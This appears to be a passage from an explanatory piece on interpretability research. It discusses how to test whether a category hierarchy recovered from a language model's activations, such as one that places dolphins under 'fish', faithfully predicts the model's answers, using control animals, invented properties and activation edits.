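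Seals serve as a control because they also live in the sea, but the recovered hierarchy places them under *mammal*. Their average shift is only 0.07. If seals also had a shift of 0.65, the marine setting would explain the errors better than the hierarchy does. If dolphins had a shift of 0.07, WordNet would predict the model's answers better than the recovered hierarchy, which would then be neither plausible nor faithful. Sakata and colleagues' results suggest this second case, because the recovered hierarchy misplaces the dolphin but Llama's answers do not.

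A good score on familiar facts would not show that a model uses categories. It could have memorised that dolphins breathe air, for example, because the fact appears on so many web pages. Invented properties avoid this problem, as they did in *Latent Taxonomies*. A prompt could state that trout and herring have "morbic tissue" and then ask whether dolphins and bats have it too. A model that groups dolphins with fish should extend the property more readily to dolphins than to bats, and it could not have memorised the answer.

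One animal is too few, so researchers would repeat the test for all 50 departures. Rare names could distort the results, because a method is more likely to misplace them and a model is more likely to make mistakes about them, even if neither causes the other. Each misplaced animal therefore needs a partner that is equally rare but has the same parent in both hierarchies. The recovered hierarchy passes if the model makes more errors about the misplaced animals than about their partners, and if the errors are of the predicted kind, such as attributing gills to an animal placed under *fish* or feathers to one placed under *bird*.

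An edit can then test whether the misplacement causes the errors. If moving the dolphin's activation from *fish* to *mammal* stops the model from predicting gills, scales and eggs but doesn't change its answers about colour and size, the placement under *fish* was faithful in the strict sense, even though a zoologist would consider it wrong.
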